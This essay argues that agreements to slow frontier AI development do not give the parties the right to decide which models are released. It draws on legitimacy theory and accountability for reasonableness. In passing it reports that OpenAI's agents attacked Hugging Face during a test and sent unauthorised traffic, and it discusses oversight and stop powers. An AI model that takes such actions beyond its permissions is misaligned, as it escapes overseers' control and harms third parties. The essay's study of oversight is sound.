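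Amodei relies partly on imitation, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a job candidate picks Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he claims, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. This could well spread a practice that is easy to adopt. It is less likely to get a company to give up months of progress, because a company gains most by keeping those months while others give them up. Mowshowitz objects that the strategy also encourages the race it is meant to restrain, because Anthropic has more influence when it is at the front and must keep pace with its competitors to stay there.

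A law would bind companies that never joined an agreement. In OpenAI's reply to the second essay, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared standards. These would include limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as safety improves, and a requirement that developers prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each capability threshold. The reply does not propose a new law, as La Notizia's *Superintelligenza, OpenAI chiede limiti alle capacità dell'IA* notes, although Lehane had said in September that OpenAI would support legislation on catastrophic risks. OpenAI also complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). That complaint seems to support a law with inspections more than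 it supports standards that a rival can ignore.

### Rivalry with China

A US law would not bind developers in China. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and he would like to gain a year or two for safety work. If the United States alone slowed down by that much, it could lose its whole lead. His plan therefore depends on slowing China too, either by agreement or by restricting its supply of chips. He supports three bills to tighten chip controls.

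The United States may not be able to deny China chips and also get it to agree to inspections, since a government denied chips has less reason to let the other side's inspectors in. In TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested keeping the chip dispute out of the AI talks to improve the atmosphere. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, especially when judged by whether China would go on to push the frontier much further by itself.

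At a meeting in Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. In September they met in Washington and announced regular exchanges on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments, which gave the exchanges different names. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council called them the "AI Dialogue". China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

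Neither government promised to slow down. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 10 November his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and did not mention limits on speed. The talks were still due on 17 November. Public statements had not covered who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

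In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, he said. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. He still saw value in talks that help both governments understand the risks. A working channel might also stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not limit how fast either side builds AI.

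### Two stronger designs

The AI Futures Project defines pacing as controlling when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. Its earlier plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, put international coordination before serious domestic regulation. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* considers the reverse order, starting with rules inside the United States. Congress can bind every American developer without a treaty, the antitrust problem mostly goes away, and American inspectors can enter American data centres. However, Chinese developers remain free to continue.

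A more ambitious proposal is an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt dangerous advances until development can proceed without catastrophic risk. People could keep using current, safe AI. The agreement would cap the computing used for training and ban dangerous research. Because the parties do not trust each other, inspectors would track AI chips and verify their use. Unlike a domestic rule, the agreement would directly address the fear of losing to a rival. But it would require far more trust than the two governments have shown, since their main achievement so far is a plan to warn each other of accidents.

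The designs also differ in what they limit. A limit on capability directly restricts what people fear, but testers can miss a capability. Inspectors can check a limit on computing power before a training run ends, although computing power is only a rough guide to danger. A domestic law could use both limits, and would give inspectors some practice before any treaty depended on their work.

Amodei rejects a halt as "infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz wants him to separate the two claims by saying whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. If it would, the obstacle is enforcement, and better verification could make a pause feasible. Otherwise, the disagreement is about how dangerous AI is and how much its benefits are worth.

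### The case against slowing

Slowing AI down could also delay cures. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, a year's delay means another year of deaths that medicine could have prevented. Supporters of pacing reply that progress would still seem fast and that a catastrophe could destroy the benefits. The strength of this reply depends on the chance of catastrophe and on how much a delay reduces it, and nobody has a reliable figure for either.

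Rules could also protect the companies that ask for them from competition. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, argued that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, warned that large companies can afford the lawyers that regulation requires and would close the market to others. This objection is stronger against costly audits, which could keep a small company out, than against a waiting period for models that advance the frontier, which falls on the leaders and gives smaller rivals time to catch up. Ferguson's suspicion would be justified if an exemption let the leaders agree privately on when to release products. Felstead, who wants the law to allow safety coordination, also opposes a general exemption for AI companies.

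Trump's worry about losing the lead to China is more serious the longer the delay and the smaller the lead. A wait of 60 to 90 days is much shorter than the lead of 6 to 12 months that Amodei estimates, but the rule would apply to each new generation, so the delays could add up. And if the main danger is AI that nobody can control, building it first does not protect anyone.

### Pledges, delays and binding limits

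The September endorsements were pledges, and they were easy to make. The commitment to admit evaluators has had some effect, since Anthropic has started working with them, but it concerns oversight rather than the speed of development.

Companies have also slowed down on their own. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive cost". Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and held back the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the postponement, and called six weeks "substantial" in a field where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest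 AI model over safety concerns*.

Tech Trenches points out that outsiders cannot confirm the original date. But Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Even this critic accepts that the company postponed something. It is less certain that the delay slowed Anthropic much. METR, a non-profit that had examined the company's internal data, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic could lose six weeks of a year and still make almost 1.8 times the progress of the year before. A delay to one training run also does not stop the rest of the company's research.

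Binding limits on speed are still proposals. Congress would have to pass the 60- to 90-day wait, and the United States and China would have to agree to a halt. So far, companies have slowed down separately, and each can start again when it chooses. Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether its safety work is good enough for it to begin training.

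## Why agreeing on speed does not settle what may be released

Even if every frontier company kept to a pacing agreement, someone would still have to decide who may use the models that already exist. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that if developers stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT as they do today. Companies' safety policies also treat development and deployment separately. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* has one heading for the conditions under which a company would halt deployment and another for halting development.

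Anthropic's 14-day rule concerns only speed. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the rule, which keeps a new model out of research on better models for 14 days but does not stop Anthropic from selling it to the public on the first day. Häggström, who wants development to stop altogether, finds 14 days absurdly short, but extending the wait to 14 months would still not restrict public release.

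Other measures concern only release. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models. The pause does not restrict what its researchers do with them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic also proposed that the government be able to block the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

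| Measure | Limit on building the next model | Limit on releasing a model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Researchers may not use the new model to improve its successors | None |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Training starts later | None on existing models |
| Anthropic's release pause | None | No general release of new frontier models |
| Proposed government power over deployment | None | Government may block dangerous models |
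| Amodei's proposed capability thresholds | No training past a threshold without matching safety | No deployment past a threshold without matching safety |

A permanent ban on a type of AI would settle both how fast to develop it and whether to release it. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI for good, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The bill would still leave open who may use weaker models, including those that can already find security holes in most software.

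### The argument

1. A pacing agreement fixes how fast capabilities advance, and it binds its parties.
2. A deployment criterion fixes which capability may be used, by whom and with what safeguards. It exposes some people who are not parties to harm, and excludes others from a benefit.
3. The parties' consent justifies terms only among themselves.

Therefore, success in slowing down does not give the parties the right to decide what is released.

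The argument depends mostly on the claim about consent. Suppose two factories on a river agree to expand at half the speed they had planned, and both keep their word. Neither can complain about the other, but the village downstream never agreed to anything. The agreement gives the factories no right to decide how much waste the village must put up with, even if slower expansion happens to reduce it.

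Something other than the factories' agreement has to justify the waste, such as a law or a fair hearing. It need not be the consent of every villager, since no technology could meet that standard. The argument also does not prove that AI companies have no right to decide about release. Someone who thinks a company may sell or withhold its own product as it likes can accept every step, but then the right comes from ownership, and the company had it before it agreed to slow down.

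Agreements between governments are a harder case because a government can commit its citizens. If the United States and China signed a treaty, they could claim the consent of far more people than companies making a pact could, but not the consent of Brazilians or Kenyans. Citizens also do not authorize their government to decide who gets a capability just by letting it negotiate a limit on how fast AI is developed.

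Slowing down affects outsiders too, since a patient may die waiting for a cure that faster progress would have found. So the parties also owe outsiders a justification for the pace, which extends the argument. The two obligations differ, though, because building more slowly usually takes nothing from anyone, while releasing a dangerous capability puts people at risk who had no part in the decision.

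### Three cases

Suppose the leading companies agree to withhold their models' ability to redesign the harmless viruses that deliver gene therapy, because the same ability could help someone make a dangerous virus. If they all keep the agreement, a research hospital that wants to treat an inherited disease can't get this help from any of them. If only one company had withheld it, the hospital could have tried a competitor. The companies' power over outsiders therefore grows as their coordination improves.

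The companies may be right to withhold the skill, but their agreement doesn't explain to a patient why her treatment counts for less than the risk to others. She needs the reasons and some way to challenge them. Perhaps the companies could have offered the skill to vetted biologists, as Anthropic planned to do. Their pact gives them no reason to look for such an arrangement, since none of them loses customers to the others by refusing.

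In another case, a country has release rules that its people have every reason to accept. An independent agency hears from patients, security experts and companies, publishes its reasons and allows appeals. It decides that hospitals and power companies should have 90 days to repair their software before a model that finds security flaws goes on general sale. If a developer racing with others abroad publishes the weights of a comparable model on day 30, the hospitals and power companies will have had only 30 days to make repairs. The agency had the right to make the rule, but it could not ensure the protection that the rule was meant to provide.

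Companies and hospitals that use AI are in a similar position under European law. If they discover a serious risk, they must suspend their own use and notify the provider and the authorities. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that they have no say in whether the system keeps running elsewhere. A person who is refused a loan can ask for an explanation of the system's role and complain to an authority, which only has to take the complaint into account. These rights suit someone who wants a decision reconsidered, but they do not let her stop a model.

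In the remaining case, a government delays release while training continues. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) recommends something like this. It proposes letting investment and research continue at full speed, but testing each new model thoroughly before it becomes broadly available, as drugs are tested before they reach pharmacies.

If the government holds every model back for six months and a company finishes a new one every three months, the company's staff will be using a model two generations newer than the one the public gets. If they use it to build its successor, the delay has not slowed the part of AI development that worries Amodei most. The comparison with drugs also fails here, because a drug in a laboratory cannot leave by itself or help design the next drug. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any question of release arose, so even a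 perfectly fair decision about release would have come too late to prevent the attack.

### Objections

A pacing agreement needs a standard for when development can move on, so it seems to contain criteria already. For example, the capability thresholds in Amodei's proposed law could block either training or deployment. To that extent, the argument's sharp distinction between speed and release is a simplification.

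A standard for building the next model does not necessarily settle who may use the present one. A model could pass every test of whether its developer can control it and still be very good at designing viruses. Passing would let the company continue its research but leave open whether a hobbyist should have access. Where an agreement does set terms for release, someone has to choose them. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei would leave the thresholds to a qualified agency and proposes none himself. Mowshowitz asks who would decide what the plan's risk assessments must contain and whether they are good enough.

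Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, argues in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong* that those who profit from AI should not be the only ones deciding how much risk societies accept. Demis Hassabis and his team have been developing an oversight body that would set standards as a partnership between companies and government. Ramos warns that companies would have too much influence over how such a body is run and financed. Writing the criteria into a pacing agreement does not remove this difficulty, because those who write the agreement would then have to justify their power to decide what may be released as well as how fast development proceeds.

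Another objection, based on the country in the second case, is that criteria will be undercut without coordination. OpenAI's safety framework is evidence for this. According to 80,000 Hours, the company updated it in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a rule makes a company's standards depend on those of its least careful rival.

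The objection shows that good criteria need coordination to work, but coordination would make bad criteria work just as well. It also does not show that the coordination has to be about speed. Countries could agree that defenders always get new hacking capabilities first, without agreeing on the pace of research. And if a rival cuts corners, someone has to decide whether that justifies exposing the public to more risk, a decision that OpenAI's framework leaves to OpenAI.

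Amodei's more appealing reply is that society must have a say in how AI is used, and that pacing would leave more time for public deliberation. This is probably the best reason for someone who cares about legitimacy to support pacing, because nobody can hold a serious public inquiry into a capability if a newer model overtakes it before the first hearing.

But time only helps if somebody uses it for that purpose. On 29 September 2026, 17 days after Amodei's first essay, Donald Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, describes it as a "morally binding" commitment that leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. He adds that governments in the Global South took no part.

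The American public had no part in the agreement either. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction to allow time for safeguards. These figures show some public support for a slowdown, but not which capabilities the same people would want released once the safeguards existed. If the extra time is meant to let the public decide that, the agreement has to keep the slowdown in place until they have. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would also let a citizens' assembly decide the pace.

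The last objection is that a good enough outcome justifies a decision, whoever made it. If a handful of executives prevent an epidemic by withholding a capability, it seems perverse to object that nobody elected them. In an emergency this is surely right, just as a passenger may grab the wheel of a bus to avoid a crash. But acting in an emergency does not give the executives, or the passenger, the right to stay in control afterwards.

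People need a reason to trust a release decision when it is made, and they mostly can't judge it by its outcome because nobody knows the outcome yet. Sometimes they can't do so afterwards either. Years later, it is still unclear whether OpenAI's delay of GPT-2 did any good.

People also disagree about what a good outcome is. Sam Altman told Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Austin answers that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. How many cures would make up for a higher risk of cyberattacks, and does it matter if the cures go to one country and the attacks hit another? Someone who appeals to the outcome has already answered these questions for everyone else.

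A person who believes that only results matter will still reject the claim about consent. But they have to predict who will make good decisions about release, and a successful slowdown is weak evidence of that. A company that has kept a 60-day waiting period has shown that it can keep a promise under pressure, but this doesn't show that it can weigh a patient's needs against a stranger's safety.

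### Who can say no

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) argues that humans give control away to AI one delegation at a time, in organisations where nobody is in a position to refuse. It does not call for a slowdown. It defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it while that can still change the outcome, and to answer for it if they fail to. An off switch is not enough if nobody has the authority, information and time to use it.

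They want everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

1. Which person in the organisation can stop a project, and who takes responsibility for letting it go ahead?
2. Which outsiders review that decision, and what power do they have if they object?
3. What should follow once AI is producing new AI too quickly for people to review?

The authors simplify this to three questions for a hospital or bank considering a system: who checked it, who could have stopped it, and who is responsible for the outcome? They expect companies with good answers to sell more, because a hospital can defend to its patients its decision to use their systems. They concede that this works only if buyers ask these questions.

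An answer must include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a way to stop the system, and it must state honestly whether anyone has used or tested it. A statement that a hospital "takes safety seriously" would not count. A hospital that uses AI to sort scans might instead say that its head of radiology has been able to switch the system off since 1 March, that doctors overruled it in 40 of 1,000 cases, and that an outside observer watched a test of the switch in April.

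The paper proposes three measures. Companies would record who made each important decision and who objected beforehand. An outside supervisor, paid from a common fund, would work inside each company with the power to stop training runs above a set amount of computing, the release of models above a set capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed environment. Each company would also publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it.

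The authors consider a gap between those two times a warning sign, not a measure of danger. They worry more about "review debt", which builds up when a company trains or releases a new model before it has dealt with what it found in the last one. In the OpenAI case, engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

The paper adds to the argument about consent by pointing out that the same supervisor could stop a training run or a release. One institution could therefore decide both pace and permission, even though the two decisions need separate reasons. The paper also shows a weakness in pacing agreements, since a company can sincerely promise to slow down without having anyone on staff who could make it do so.

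A company could publish its answers and its two times now, without waiting for rivals. The supervisor would need a contract to be able to stop things, and that contract would take effect only when enough companies had signed. The authors accept that a contract binds only those who sign it, and that a company facing an expensive stop could withdraw or move the work abroad. They think lasting oversight will need a law.

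The paper does not settle when a capability should be withheld. In the medical case, the companies could answer every question by naming the executive who withheld the gene-therapy skill, the outsider who checked the decision and the person who could have reversed it, and the patient would still have had no say. The contract would set a capability level for release, but the paper does not say what that level should be or how much risk is acceptable. The independent body that would judge the answers has places for AI safety, public health, investment, law and a sector that uses AI, but none reserved for patients or the general public. The paper comes close to this problem in its discussion of informed consent, which notes that few people have been asked about the AI in their hospital, bank or court.

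Their evidence is also modest. They list 50 older arrangements, from football referees to bank supervisors, that let someone refuse or check, but they say these are illustrations and do not prove that the arrangements would work for AI. Three of the four authors disclose that they develop tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

### What each problem needs from the other

Release rules need some control over pace, or testers will always be judging a model that the company has already replaced. Rivals must also be under similar rules, so that a careful country or company does not lose its users to a careless one.

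Pacing also needs release rules because they would reduce the incentive to race, much of which comes from the chance to reach customers first. If no company could sell a dangerous capability until it had met the same conditions as its rivals, developing it early would be worth less, and a smaller penalty would be enough to keep companies in an agreement to slow down. This would work less well for a company that profits from using its best model internally.

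An agreement on pace is also easier to sustain if outsiders do not see it as a way to exclude them. China has voiced concern that American calls for a slowdown are a coordinated attempt to stop it from catching up, according to Observer. The head of the FTC distrusts the companies' motives for different reasons. A promise to give others useful capabilities on fair terms, with a way to contest a refusal, would weaken both objections.

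The companies or governments that negotiate a waiting period could specify in the agreement which body will decide on release when the period ends, and to whom that body answers. If they don't, the developers will decide by default, because they have the models.

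## What makes a deployment criterion legitimate

Legitimacy is the right to decide, and an AI company that decides by default who may use its models does not get that right from its power to do so. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, give legitimacy two parts. The people who run an institution must be morally justified in making rules and penalizing those who break them. The people under the rules must also have a reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, that does not depend on whether they like each rule. A club member has such a reason because she agreed when she joined to follow the rules, including those she dislikes.

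Suppose an agency refuses a small hospital access to a model that finds security flaws. If the agency is legitimate, the hospital has a reason not to borrow a larger hospital's account, even if it thinks the refusal was a mistake. It can complain and press for a better rule. If the agency is not legitimate, the hospital may still comply for fear of a fine, but the agency isn't entitled to its support.

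### Correct, lawful, expert and popular decisions

Someone can accept a verdict of "not guilty" after a fair trial while believing that the defendant did it. *From General Principles to Procedural Values*, an article on the ethics of digital health, uses this example to distinguish right decisions from legitimate ones. Similarly, if an agency withholds an AI's gene-therapy skill after a fair hearing, its decision is legitimate even if it later proves wrong because the agency overestimated the danger.

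A lawful decision can still lack legitimacy. Suppose a statute lets a minister choose who gets a hacking model without explaining her choice, and she picks companies that donated to her party. The statute permits this, but the companies she refused have no reason to respect her decision.

A surgeon usually knows better than her patient whether an operation will help, but she is not allowed to operate if he refuses. Her expertise is a reason to take her advice seriously, but it does not give her the right to decide for him.

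Buchanan and Keohane say an institution has "sociological" legitimacy when people widely believe it has the right to rule. That belief can be false. For example, if a company hides a failed safety test and most people welcome the product, their approval does not justify the release. The belief still matters in practice because institutions depend on people's cooperation.

An institution can be legitimate without being fully just. People disagree about what justice requires, so if only fully just institutions had the right to rule, no institution could win general support. Progress towards justice also needs institutions that work. Someone who thinks poor countries should get a medical capability for free can therefore accept an agency as legitimate even if it decides otherwise, and campaign to change the decision. Buchanan and Keohane deny legitimacy to institutions that commit extreme injustice,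 which they understand as persistent violation of basic human rights.

### The decider and the criterion

An elected president has a better claim than a company to decide for a nation, but he can still decide badly. In *Beyond Accountability*, an article on US federal agencies, Bressman criticises the idea that presidential control over policy makes agencies legitimate, arguing that it neglects the danger of arbitrary decisions. If a president gave a hacking model only to firms whose directors had praised him, the criterion would be indefensible even though voters had elected him.

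A company might announce that hospitals, water companies and people who maintain widely used software will get a new model that finds software flaws 90 days before everyone else. A well-informed public might have written the same rule, but the public did not authorise the company to write it, and the company can drop it next week.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, has a separate test for each failure. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), he asks what people use power for, whether they follow appropriate procedures, and whether they are the right people to exercise it. The company in the example passes the first test and could pass the second by publishing its reasons and hearing complaints. It fails the third, and Lazar thinks people who live under this kind of power are not collectively governing themselves.

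These tests may not apply to a company that withholds a product, because a shop that refuses to sell something does not usually govern anyone. Lazar says that governing involves setting and enforcing rules, and in particular shaping power relations among the people under them. An access rule that gives large banks a tool for finding security flaws in software, and denies it to their small competitors, seems to fit this description, whereas a decision about the price of a chatbot mostly does not.

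Erman and Furendal, in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, similarly argue that companies that help write international rules may add accountability and transparency, but currently lack the right kind of authority to make global governance more democratic. Greater openness would not solve this problem. Nor would rewriting a bad criterion, because a decider without authority has to obtain it or hand over the decision.

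Some decisions may not be anyone's to make. *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy* (Erman and Furendal, 2026) puts the question of what should be under control at all before that of who should have a say. For example, a body entitled to restrict help with viruses might not be entitled to restrict help with political satire. In *Lecture I* (2024), Lazar looks beyond release and asks on what basis AI companies consider themselves democratically authorised to build such disruptive systems in the first place.

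### Where the right to decide could come from

Political scientists who study the European Union often divide legitimacy by its source. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) recounts Fritz Scharpf's distinction between input legitimacy, which comes from people's participation in making rules, and output legitimacy, which comes from rules that solve people's problems. Scharpf considered both necessary, but he thought the European Union had to rely mainly on output because Europeans lacked the common identity that would make them support decisions taken in their name.

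Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which concerns what happens between the public's demands and the final policy. *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (Schmidt, 2019) lists five criteria for it: efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness. For a rule that imposes a 90-day delay on a model that finds software flaws, the input might be a vote in parliament, the throughput would be honest tests and open hearings, and the output would be repaired software.

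Schmidt (2012) argues in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* that a bad process, or throughput, damages both input and output legitimacy. If a developer pressured its testers to pass a model, parliament's vote for a testing rule would mean little, and nobody could rely on the claim that the model was safe. A company acting alone can deliver good outcomes and improve its process, but the people its decision affects have almost no say in it. Erman and Furendal (2024) warn in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* that discussions of AI governance easily miss this lack of input when they consider only good and bad outcomes.

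The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that one person normally has authority over another if the second would act better on the reasons she already has by following the first's instructions than by deciding for herself. Authority of this kind does not depend on a vote. A hospital already has reason to protect its patients, but it cannot test a model for hidden dangers. If an agency's testers are reliable, the hospital does better to follow their verdict than to guess, and it should let the verdict replace its own judgement instead of treating it as one more opinion.

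This kind of authority covers only the questions on which its holder has an advantage. A company with excellent testers might have authority on whether a filter stops dangerous requests, but it has no such advantage in deciding how much risk of an epidemic to accept for a cure for an inherited disease. Raz's account explains well why people should believe a competent tester, but it is less useful for deciding who should set the acceptable risk.

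Buchanan and Keohane wrote about bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules that affect people in many countries. Decisions about AI releases have the same reach, since a model released in California can help an attacker or a patient almost anywhere. They reject three simple standards for such bodies:

- Requiring the consent of every state would give tyrannies a veto.
- The consent of democratic states is not enough. Weak states often cannot afford to stay out, officials take many decisions that voters never see, and some of the people affected live elsewhere.
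- Global democracy is out of reach, because there is no world public that debates and decides together.

They still expect an institution to have the continuing consent of democratic states. It must also respect basic human rights, provide benefits that no feasible alternative would greatly exceed, and live up to its own procedures and goals. They treat these last three tests as matters of degree. The institution must also give outsiders the information they need to judge it and challenge its goals, and there must be independent groups able to use that information.

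The demand for information matters most in practice, since outsiders can rarely check directly whether the other demands are met. Buchanan and Keohane compare outsiders to a used-car buyer, who can infer that something is wrong if the seller will not let a mechanic inspect the car. Similarly, outsiders can tell whether a developer refuses to answer questions about its safety procedure, even if they cannot tell whether it followed that procedure.

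It also matters whom an institution answers to. The World Bank was highly accountable, but to its largest donors. An AI company likewise answers to its investors and customers, who may not be the people a release puts in danger. Making the company more accountable to investors and customers would not help anyone else the release endangers.

Another approach is to consider what the people who lose a decision could accept. In *Distributive Justice and the Use of Summary Measures of Population Health Status*, Daniels discusses why a majority may bind a minority that thinks the decision morally wrong. A vote is enough to settle a matter of taste, such as the choice between vanilla and chocolate ice cream, but the losers in a moral dispute need a better justification than being outnumbered. If the majority gives reasons of a kind the minority also considers relevant, the minority can at least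 see that it has not lost to a mere preference. Reasons that rest on religious faith do not qualify, because people of other faiths cannot be expected to accept them.

If a company denies a biologist access to a model because it might help design a virus, she can see why that risk matters, even if she thinks the company gave it too much weight. A person at risk from an early release could not be expected to accept investors' desire for a launch before the end of the quarter as a reason for it.

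Daniels would use calculations of benefit and harm to inform a discussion, but he denies that they can replace one. In 1990, an Oregon state commission ranked medical treatments by cost and benefit. It placed capping a tooth above removing an appendix, because an appendectomy cost about $4,000 and the same money would cap many teeth. A calculation about AI could go wrong in the same way. Saving one minute for each of 100 million users adds up to about 190 years, more than the combined remaining lives of four people who each had 40 years left. Few people would accept the deaths of those four as a fair exchange for the minutes.

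### Four conditions from health care

Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin turned this idea into a procedure for insurers and public health services, which have to refuse some treatments that would help. Fair-minded people disagree about whom to refuse but may still agree on how to decide. Daniels and Sabin (2008) report in *Accountability for reasonableness* that health systems in Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Sweden use the approach. *Fair priority setting in gene-editing research*, an article from April 2026, applies it to choosing which diseases researchers should work on.

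Its four conditions are publicity, relevance, appeal and enforcement. To see what they would require of an AI developer, suppose a developer gives 100 organisations access to a flaw-finding model for 90 days before general release, and refuses a regional hospital's request to join them.

Under the publicity condition, the developer would publish its reasons along with its decision. A system card might already contain the test results, but the developer would also have to explain how it chose the 100 organisations and why it settled on 90 days instead of 30. Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, writes, "There must be no secrets where justice is involved". A published record also lets outsiders compare cases and notice if the developer admits a bank but refuses a hospital that uses the same software.

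*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) argues that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine whether those who govern them have the authority to do so and use it legitimately. Lazar therefore thinks that the powerful owe an explanation to the whole community, not only to the person whose case they decided, a point that *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) stresses in its summary of his view.

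Relevant reasons are ones that everyone affected can accept as bearing on the decision. For the hospital, these could include how many people depend on its software and whether it has staff who can use the tool safely. A rival's release is a harder case. If attackers can already use a similar model, holding this one back prevents less harm. A patient could accept that as relevant, but not the developer's fear of losing customers. OpenAI's policy of possibly relaxing its requirements after a competitor's release would therefore meet the condition only if the reason for relaxing them was that keeping them would prevent less harm.

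Reasons that pass this test can still conflict. Daniels imagines two patients who need the same heart, one of whom would live 2 years with it and the other 20. The first might reasonably demand a lottery, since it is her only chance. Similarly, a cloud company with early access would protect far more people than the hospital would, but the hospital could also ask for a fair chance. The relevance condition limits the arguments each side may make, but it does not determine whom the developer should choose.

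Experts alone cannot be sure of meeting this condition. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities of a wait time management* examined a programme for shortening medical waiting times, in which most expert panels used similar reasons. The study found the condition only partly met because the public had taken no part, so nobody knew whether people outside the panels would have found the same reasons relevant.

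The appeal condition would let the hospital challenge the refusal with new evidence, such as evidence that criminals had started attacking its equipment. People who face the risk also need a way to appeal. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program might ask for a longer delay because she can't repair the flaws in 90 days. An appeal that takes six months would help neither of them. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, it has to hear objections first, because a successful appeal afterwards couldn't undo the release.

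Someone must also enforce the other three conditions. Daniels accepts either voluntary or public regulation, but a developer that has only promised to give reasons can stop giving them when they become embarrassing. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) object that Google alone decided how to set a danger threshold for its models, whether a model had crossed it and what to do next. They want government, academics and civil society to help set and oversee such thresholds.

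The conditions fit health care better than AI in one respect. Members of a health plan share the aim of meeting their different needs from a limited budget, so they have a common standard for judging what is relevant. A family whose water supply becomes easier to attack because of an AI model has not joined any such plan with the developer, and may get nothing from the model.

The original conditions also allow officials to reason on the public's behalf without letting the public decide anything. Newer criteria for health financing add "voice", meaning direct and influential public participation, according to *What justifies public engagement in health financing decisions?* Giving the public one seat on a committee may not achieve this. Daniels cites research on Canadian-style priority setting in which one lay member of a heart committee was less effective than three on a cancer committee.

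### Rules that people can know in advance

Under the rule of law, officials exercise power through rules that are public, general and known in advance. Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, explained the idea in *The Morality of Law* (1964) with a story about a king who fails to make law in eight ways. Among other mistakes, he decides each case separately, keeps his rules secret and applies new ones to past actions.

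If the rules for releasing AI are public, outsiders can see whether officials follow them. If the rules are general, they cover every model with a given capability, and officials cannot use them to punish one company for criticising the government. A developer that knows the rules in advance can plan its safeguards before it pays for training, instead of learning afterwards that it is not allowed to sell the model.

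These requirements are in tension with Daniels and Sabin's approach. Daniels does not ask decision-makers to state all their principles beforehand, because he expects people to work out good reasons as they face real cases. That suits a technology whose dangers keep changing, but it makes decisions hard for developers to predict. A sensible compromise would fix in advance which models need a review, who decides, how long the review may take and what the possible outcomes are. The reasons given in each case could then guide later decisions, as court judgments do.

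A rule can be public, general and known in advance and still be a bad one. Lawmakers could, for example, reserve all the strongest models for companies with annual revenue above $10 billion and publish the rule years ahead. Small companies and hospitals would have little reason to accept it.

### Five questions for a government review

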